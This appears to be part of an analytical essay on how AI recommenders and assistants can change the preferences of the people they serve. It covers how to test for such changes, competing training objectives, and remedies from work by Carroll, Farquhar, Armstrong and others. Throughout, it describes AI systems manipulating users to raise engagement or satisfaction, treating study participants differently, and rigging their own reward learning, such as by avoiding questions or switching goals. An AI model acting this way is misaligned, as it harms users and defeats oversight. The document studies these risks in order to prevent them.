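Preferences change without any system. The usual evidence is that scores on the same measure correlate less the further apart they are taken, which Bagaïni and colleagues found for attitudes to risk. They also estimated that only 25% of the differences between people on behavioural tasks were free of random error, compared with 61% for general questions about willingness to take risks. If a study used one kind of measure before exposure to the system and the other after, even an unchanged preference would give a correlation of no more than √(0.25 × 0.61) = 0.39. A low correlation is therefore not evidence of change by itself, and has to be compared with the correlation in the unexposed group.

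Suppose natural drift adds a variance of 0.5 to everyone's preference over the month. If two channels then have a covariance of 4.5 in the exposed group and 1.5 in the unexposed group, the app accounts for 3/4.5, or two thirds, of the exposed group's covariance. A researcher who compared users only with their own baseline would get 3.5/4.5, or 78%, wrongly attributing the drift to the app. If there is no unexposed group, several measurements in the months before first use can at least show how fast people were already changing.

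The unexposed group may not stay unexposed, because friends who keep sending them clips may make them want short videos too. Suppose this adds 1 to the variance of their preferences. The covariance between their channels then rises to 2, and the app's apparent share in the exposed group falls from three quarters to a half. Researchers can avoid some of this by randomising whole schools or towns, but they then need more people, because people in the same school or town resemble one another. If they have already randomised individuals, they can check whether unexposed people with more exposed friends changed more. If friends influence preferences in the same direction as the app, the measured difference is a conservative estimate of the app's effect.

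Channels may also change at different speeds. In the trial of friendlier and colder AIs, people's view of the AI as a tool or a friend had settled by the end of the first week, but their sadness at parting from it rose mostly in the fourth. A team that measured everything after ten days would have found that its channels disagreed and might have dismissed the early changes as bias. Comparing each channel with the unexposed group on several dates helps avoid this mistake. If the study has already ended and only one channel changed, it is worth measuring the others again later, though they may never change.

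Dropout is most dangerous when it depends on the version people received, for instance if people leave because they dislike the app. In the experiment on X, 22.7% of people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues dealt with this by calculating Lee bounds. This method equalizes the rates by removing people from the group with less dropout, which here would be about 2% of that group. Researchers calculate the result once without the highest scorers and once without the lowest, and report the range. Similar dropout rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because enthusiasts may have left one group and sceptics the other. Baseline scores can reveal this, which is another reason to collect them.

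### When developers train against the test

If developers keep whichever version of the app passes the test, they are again running an outer loop, and they may select versions that pass while still changing what people want. A version could leave the tested preference unchanged but alter a related one, such as the preference for watching alone rather than with friends. Its effects could also appear only after the last measurement. Or it might treat participants differently from other users, much as the model trained on simulated feedback learned to do with the susceptible 2%.

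The best protection is for an independent team to run the test and withhold detailed results from the developers, who could otherwise optimise against them. That team can also change the tasks, dates and preference being tested between rounds, and compare what the system recommends to participants with what it recommends to similar people outside the study. If developers have already used the test to choose between versions of the system, data they never used for that purpose can still provide some evidence. Data from outages and old staggered rollouts can be useful for this reason, despite their other weaknesses.

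### Later wellbeing and endorsement

Even a perfect version of this test shows only whether the app changed a preference. To judge whether the change was good for people, researchers need outcomes outside the three channels, most obviously wellbeing, and the result can depend on when they measure it. Kirk and colleagues found that, straight after a conversation, friendlier AIs lifted people's mood by 2.5 points more than colder ones on a 100-point scale. A team that measured only mood would have reported a benefit, but the lift shrank over the month, and at the end there was no difference in emotional health.

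The comparison group matters just as much. People who discussed personal matters with the AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations), but they were no worse off than people who had talked to an AI only once. The political group had improved, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm. This is only suggestive, because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomise people between one session and a month.

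Measuring wellbeing doesn't show where a preference came from. In the experiment on X, attitudes changed but reported wellbeing didn't, and an app could make people happier by serving a preference they already had. Wellbeing questionnaires also rely on self-reports, so it helps to add records of sleep or time spent with friends.

Researchers can also tell people how their preferences changed and ask whether they are glad of it, but they should do this only after the final measurement. In *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, Hessler, Simon and colleagues had people read a text that contradicted their views on television violence. Those who learned their original answers beforehand reported less change, apparently because they wanted to seem consistent. If the woman saw her baseline record too early, she might adjust her answers in the same way, and the shift would look smaller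 than it was.

The wording of the explanation may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told people how often an AI's medical recommendations were wrong, expressing this as either its accuracy or its risk of error. People who were told the risk were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes or adopt its bias. Similarly, people might respond differently to "the app helped you discover short videos" than to "the app made you want short videos", though both could describe the same data, so researchers should randomise the wording.

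The app may have changed people's standards along with their preferences. Bob, once converted, approves of conspiracy theories. If the woman now loves short videos, she'll probably be glad she does, and her approval may be another effect of the app. To investigate this, researchers can describe the change to people before they use the app and ask whether they would welcome it, then ask again after the washout. They can also ask the unexposed group. If only exposed people approve, the app may have induced their approval.

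Approval that comes after the change could still be well founded. People who have never heard an opera are poor judges of whether they would be glad to have come to love it, and those who now love it may have learned something the others can't know. Disapproval is easier to interpret, because an influence that makes people want something more would usually make them approve of it more too. When people still object after weeks of use, as those who set limits on their own phones apparently did, that is good evidence that the change didn't serve them.

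### From results to conclusions

In the table, "before-and-after correlation" means the correlation between one channel before first use and a different channel afterwards.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Channels agree after use, with no baseline and no unexposed group | People now have this preference, unless the channels share an error. Its origin is unknown. |
| Baseline scores already showed the preference, and both groups match afterwards in means, covariances and before-and-after correlation | The preference was there before the system. Any induced shift was too small for the study to detect. |
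| The exposed group has a higher covariance between channels and a lower before-and-after correlation than the unexposed group, including after the washout | The system caused a lasting shift that differed between people, if researchers have ruled out a shared error. |
| The same differences appear during use but disappear after the washout | The system caused a temporary shift or a shared error. |
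| Only the means differ between the groups | The system changed everyone by a similar amount, or biased every score equally. A difference that survives the washout favours a real shift. |
| Agreement and the before-and-after correlation both rise, but the covariance between channels doesn't | The measurements became more accurate. There is no sign of an induced shift. |
| Both groups change by the same amount | Natural drift, repeated measurement or the influence of exposed friends could explain it. The change is no evidence against the system and doesn't clear it. |
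| One channel changes and the others don't | That channel is biased, or the others are slower. Researchers should measure again later. |
| Existing users lose the system and nothing changes | The system isn't needed to maintain the preference. It may still have caused it. |
| People feel better, or approve of the change | The change may have been good for them. This is no evidence that the preference existed before. |

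## Choosing which preferences the system should be trained to serve

Even if the full test shows that the video app caused the woman's liking for short videos, she could fairly reply that it is still her liking. Teachers, friends and therapists also change people's preferences, as when a teacher gives a pupil a love of the cello. Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept this point, since influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran add that public health campaigns deliberately try to change what smokers want.

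So a preference isn't bad just because a system caused it. But a music teacher has reasons to think the pupil's life will go better with music in it, whereas a recommender's score may rise more when a user craves clips than when they love the cello. Developers therefore have to decide whose judgement the score should reflect, and the woman's judgement before she had the app is only one option.

### Preferences that fit what is on offer

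People sometimes adjust what they want to what they can get, like the fox in Aesop's fable that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983) and asked why a society should aim to satisfy wants that its own constraints have shaped. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in India who had come to accept lower pay than men, or violence at home, as part of life. If a woman in that position says she is satisfied, her answer is poor evidence that she has what she needs.

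A recommender also controls what people can get within the app. If the woman's feed offers nothing longer than a minute, she may stop wanting longer films there. She would then click on the short clips, respond to them and say she likes them.

Some adapted preferences are sensible. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming is better off than one who still longs to run marathons. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational, and that the test is whether the person would endorse them on reflection.

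Adaptive preferences are also a problem for the obvious remedy of serving whatever people wanted before the system arrived. A woman who never had the chance to learn an instrument may have stopped wanting to learn one long before she started using the system.

### Alice and the poet

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food.

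The assistant has good reason to give weight to her first request, because it anticipated the second. But the assistant can't reasonably refuse the second forever, because her health may have improved, or she may have decided that the diet isn't worth it. To tell a considered change of mind from a passing craving, the assistant could ask her to confirm the change the next day, after lunch, when a craving would probably have gone.

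A delay wouldn't help in the other version of the case, where developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up regularly eating fast food without guilt, and is truly satisfied. She might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help. Yet her orders, her bodily responses and her answers to a questionnaire could all indicate that she wants the fast food.

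People's earlier preferences shouldn't always take priority over their later ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered a man who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. Now he is older and has no wish to write. Parfit asked whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems. It seems to give him little reason, if any.

In Carroll and colleagues' adaptation of the case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he was a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet, which would change his preferences, and then keep him in a life he hated.

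They call situations like these normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy in their Dynamic Reward MDP is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because the original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them. Preferences can also change without creating ambiguity. If every version of a user would choose the same spam filter, it doesn't matter which version the developer asks.

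The ambiguity can't be resolved mathematically, since Bob's figures apply equally well to the woman whose AI trainer gets her off the couch. A single reward function could depend on the person's changing preferences, as it does on other facts about the world, but somebody would still have to decide how much each version of the person counts.

### A simulation that counts earlier preferences

One response is to count the preferences of several versions of a person at once. Carroll and colleagues tried this in their 2022 simulation of a recommender. They represented each preference and each item of content as a direction, like a compass bearing. An item produces the most engagement when it points the same way as the user's preference, and none when it is at right angles to it. An item that points the opposite way has a negative value.

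At each step, a simulated user saw a selection of items and picked one, with a higher chance of picking items that better matched their preference. The user's preference then moved towards what it would be convenient to prefer. Someone who keeps seeing one kind of item expects more of it, and so benefits from liking it. These users resemble Elster's fox, except that they learn to like what they can get.

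The users' preferences started at about 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random when their preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees. A recommender could therefore earn more engagement by shifting users' preferences to those angles, because users would then pick the best match more reliably.

The researchers inferred preferences from clicks, as a real developer would have to. They generated 10,000 ten-step histories and trained a neural network on 7,500 of them. The network uses the items a user has seen and clicked on to estimate the probability of each preference the user might have next. A formula for how people choose, which the researchers assumed they knew, turns these probabilities into a prediction of the next click. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit users' actual clicks.

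Researchers forecast the effect of a new recommender by simulating how a user would respond to it. They let the recommender select items, then drew a simulated click from a network's prediction of what the user would choose. They added the items and the click to the user's history and repeated the process, so the network could estimate what the user would want several steps later.

They also needed a baseline for natural preference shift, which would ideally be how people would change if they could see all available content and choose freely. As a rough substitute, they used a recommender that selects items at random, which doesn't steer anyone. They then scored the items users picked against users' preferences at that moment, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with the random recommender.

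| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender clearly got the highest engagement. But it had driven users towards one region of the compass, where they chose items that, on average, they would have been indifferent to at the start and would have disliked under their natural preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far.

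Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised versions of the recommender on the sum of all three scores, so the penalty is a loss of credit for items that the user's other versions wouldn't have liked. It raised the long-horizon recommender's score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 and cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a drop of about 30%, and it leaves engagement below that of the ordinary short-sighted recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the drop slight, but it would matter to a company that depends on advertising.

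The penalised recommender also served people's initial preferences better than their current ones. This is understandable when two of the three scores are based on preferences other than the user's current ones, but a real user might find the feed out of date.

Those results come from training and scoring with full access to the simulated users. When the researchers used only the network they had trained on clicks, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated how well the unpenalised, manipulative recommender would score. It estimated that this recommender's three scores would add up to 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. For natural preferences, it predicted a score of 1.48 instead of −1.83. From these estimates, a developer would correctly identify the safer recommender but could be badly misled about whether the unpenalised one was safe enough.

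The simulation has other limits, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. The users were simulated, the researchers knew the formula by which they chose, and the setting was designed to reward manipulation. The predictions held up fairly well when the researchers tested a wrong formula, but real users could depart from the formula in many other ways. The simulation therefore shows that a penalty can work, but not how much manipulation there is to prevent on a real service.

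### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a developer could adopt when preferences change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it should prevent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Ignoring how people feel as things happen | Making people easier to please can pay |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Judging before people have learned from experience | Earlier objections count for nothing |
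| Initial reward | The person at the start | Gaining by changing the person's standards | It can lock people in, or make them miserable |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Holding people to their starting point | It can't help people improve on their natural development, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but only under policies that leave their development unchanged | All influence | Often only inaction qualifies |
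| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Changing people now for a later gain | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Serving distorted preferences | Somebody has to choose, and the system can still lead the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaving any version worse off than with no system | Often only inaction qualifies |

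Final reward is the most dangerous of these. Under real-time reward, it takes three steps for converting Bob to produce more reward than leaving him alone. Under final reward, it takes one, because the converted Bob values his exposure at 100, while the original Bob would have valued being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues note that the standard way of training language models on human ratings resembles final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

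Initial reward always scores the system by the person's original preferences, so changing those preferences can't make the person easier to please. But the system then keeps serving the original preferences after the person has outgrown them. If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. And if developers first measure Bob's preferences after his conversion, the best policy is to keep him converted, and to convert him again if he recovers by chance. Retraining might not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more of the same.

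Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a milder kind of lock-in. In their model, an assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values, and at each step the estimate closes a fraction λ of its gap to the user's actual values. The assistant pulls the user's values towards its estimate with strength α, while experience pulls them towards the values that suit current conditions with strength *w*. If changing conditions shift those suitable values at a constant speed *v*, the user's values end up trailing them by *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*).

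With their default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), the user trails by 40 steps' worth of change. The lag would be 20 steps' worth without the assistant's pull and 120 with a pull of 0.5. But the gap between the assistant's estimate and the user's values is *v*/λ, or ten steps' worth, however strong the pull. A developer who checked the estimate only against the user's current values would therefore get the same result whether the assistant was holding the user back a little or a lot. Faster learning by the assistant reduces the problem, but if its estimate were frozen, the lag would grow without limit.

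Tomašev and colleagues built the pull into their model and assumed that one set of values suits the conditions best. Their results are therefore a warning about a mechanism and can't show how strong it is in practice. They also cite Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person should weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves. Someone has to set those weights, and any weight on future selves gives the system an incentive to shape them.

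The two objectives that most strictly avoid influence or harm have the opposite problem. Constrained real-time reward requires a person's cognitive states, including beliefs, to develop exactly as they would have without the system. If this rule is taken literally, an assistant could break it by telling someone that a restaurant had closed. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.

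ParetoUD allows influence but gives every version of the person a veto. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if every reward function the person could have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The original Bob loses 110 points with each exposure, so he vetoes conversion, which is the result most people would want. But the tired woman on the couch has the same figures, so she vetoes her trainer.

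None of the eight objectives works in every situation, so a developer has to decide which failure would be worse in a given product. For entertainment, where users haven't asked to change, any objective less restrictive than the natural-shift reward would be hard to justify.

People sign up for fitness and language apps because they want to change, so a stated goal such as "run five kilometres by June" is a better standard for these apps than how users would have developed without them or how they feel on a given day.

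### Removing the gain from changing people

Developers can also leave the objective largely as it is but remove the reward for changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate state", meaning anything for which a reward is hard to specify and deliberate manipulation can easily do harm. Preferences are one of its main examples.

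Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues instead score each action as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. The short route is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one.

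In general, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>ā</sub>), where *U* is the total reward and *Z*<sub>ā</sub> is how the delicate state would have developed under a default action ā. The video app, for example, would score each recommendation by the clicks it would get from a woman whose preferences had developed under, say, a random feed. A frozen preference model, which holds her preferences at their current state, is a special case of this method.

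Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions on the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. All three reduced the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

The drift continued, however, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, and an accurate recommender often shows people the same topics. Even a completely random recommender changed their preferences somewhat. This is also a reason not to use a random feed as the baseline for natural preference shift, since the feed itself causes some of the shift. A group that sees no feed avoids this problem, but it can't show how each user would have developed without one.

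The method therefore removes the gain from changing a preference as a means to an end, but it doesn't prevent changes that happen as a side effect. If every best-scoring policy still has that side effect, an influence incentive remains in Carroll and colleagues' broader sense. Farquhar and colleagues say their agents are safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but the experiment on X, where switching on the algorithm moved people's attitudes, gives some reason for doubt.

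In the ice cream example, the agent still takes the short way if the person falls into the river by accident. Similarly, if the app accidentally creates a habit in the user and the developers then update the frozen preferences, the recommender will serve the habit. The calculation also depends on what would have happened to the same user under another policy. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't establish this, so developers need a simulator or strong assumptions.

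### Learning what people want without being able to steer the answer

Many systems learn what people want while already acting on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking brings 10 points and medicine brings 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask. Even if asking the mother always loses the child a point, the child will ask her, because 9 points is still more than 1.

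They call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions change which goal it can expect to end up with. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking only reveals a fact that was already settled.

A system can also rig the process by not asking. In one experiment, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but until the agent asks, it gives the banker and doctor goals equal weight. It never asks, and goes straight to the banker's money for an expected 4.9 points. Judged by the correct goal, doctor, it scores −0.1. Similarly, an app that decides when to send a satisfaction questionnaire could learn to stop asking people who are likely to complain.

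Checking that the system leaves the average answer unchanged isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to making the other side win. Whether or not it does, there is an even chance that its goal will be for white to win, so the average is unchanged. But the agent will make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues call this process unriggable but influenceable.

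A goal kept in an envelope illustrates the remedy. If someone wrote the goal down and sealed it in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. But if the goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by changing what's in the envelope.

The drawback is that people can no longer correct the system as it learns. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers must decide a great deal in advance. Alice could end up with an assistant that never manipulates her but also ignores her when she changes her mind. A settings page that the assistant can't display or describe would be a reasonable compromise, though the assistant could still influence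 what she chooses there.

### Proposals to govern how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran doubt that developers can or should keep AI from influencing preferences, and propose limits on how it does so. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. A system may then pursue a person's wellbeing only in ways that meet five conditions:

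- **Inner coherence:** the layers shouldn't conflict with one another by more than a set amount.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, the person shouldn't regret what happened by more than a set amount.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where a reference policy would have taken them.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference shouldn't be expected to grow.
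- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

Alice's case is a hard test for these conditions. By soothing her worries, the assistant makes her more coherent, because her values no longer conflict with her appetite, and she endorses the result. The assistant may stay within the limits on influence if it works slowly, and it can avoid giving her any false beliefs by never mentioning her health. The remaining safeguard, keeping her options open, depends on the assistant being uncertain about what she wants, and by then she seems very sure. Rewarding coherence between layers of preference has the same weakness as rewarding agreement between channels, because a system can achieve either by changing the person.

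The limit on influence also has a gap, because it compares expected preferences. If a team estimated these by averaging over users, an app that made half its users keener and half less keen by the same amount would show a distance of zero. This kind of shift raised the correlation between channels from 0.50 to 0.80 in the earlier model. There is a similar gap in the chess example, where the average also stays the same. A team could close the gap by comparing whole distributions or by estimating the distance for each user separately.

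Kanwal and Tran leave open most of what a developer would need to make the measurements, including how to separate the layers, which distance measures to use, how much change to tolerate and what the reference policy should be. They present the framework as a sketch and report no experiments with it. Epistemic integrity is probably the most usable condition for now, because a team can check at least some beliefs against the facts. Kanwal and Tran also separate the algorithm's choices from the design around it, which would let a team ask whether autoplay or the recommendations had changed the woman's preferences.

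They also admit that comparing people with how they would have developed without the system is the wrong standard when that development is harmful, as with addiction or discrimination. The women Nussbaum described would have kept accepting low pay if nobody had intervened. But a developer who sets this standard aside has to decide which preferences are harmful, and a company might easily classify its users' preference for a rival's app as harmful. Someone without a stake in the answer should make that decision before training starts.

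### What to do with an agreement reward

When an agreement reward is calculated from current users, the agent can raise it by changing what those users want. A team that wants to keep using agreement in training can instead calculate it from data that people provided before they used the system, because the agent cannot change that data. The team can use such data to find out which combination of viewing tasks, sensors and questions measures preferences best.

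The data will go out of date, though, and a recommender that relies on them indefinitely will keep serving users' initial preferences and risks locking them in. The team can refresh the data with measurements from newcomers or an unexposed group, which approximate what users would prefer without the system's influence. It should also let existing users correct what the model assumes about them, as long as the recommender gets no reward from the corrections.

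Pairing the reward with a penalty is harder than it looks. In the earlier example, the score includes 10 times the correlation between channels. A shift in preferences with variance *s* raises that correlation from 0.50 to (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s*), which adds 5*s*/(2 + *s*) to the score, or 3 points for a shift of variance 3. If the team subtracts one point for each unit by which the covariance between channels exceeds that of the unexposed group, the penalty for this shift is also 3 points, so the shift produces no net gain.

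But a smaller shift, with a variance of about 1.2, still raises the score by a net 0.7 points, because the correlation rises fastest while the shift is small. The team would have to subtract 2.5 points per unit to keep shifts of every size from raising the score, and more if the new habit also increased engagement. Even then, the system could raise its score by giving the channels a shared error. An error with a covariance of 0.6 adds 3 points, and the penalty would remove only 1.5, so the team would need to subtract 5 points per unit to cancel the gain.

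An advantage of this kind of penalty is that clearer questions and better sensors would still earn the full reward, because they raise the correlation without raising the covariance. But the penalty's accuracy depends on the comparison group. If the app's influence spreads to friends in the unexposed group, the penalty shrinks even though the system has influenced more people.

For most teams, dropping the agreement reward is simpler and safer. They can still report agreement, as long as they don't use it to choose between versions of the system. Engagement could still give the recommender an incentive to change what its users want, so teams would still need to limit how much it gains from doing so.
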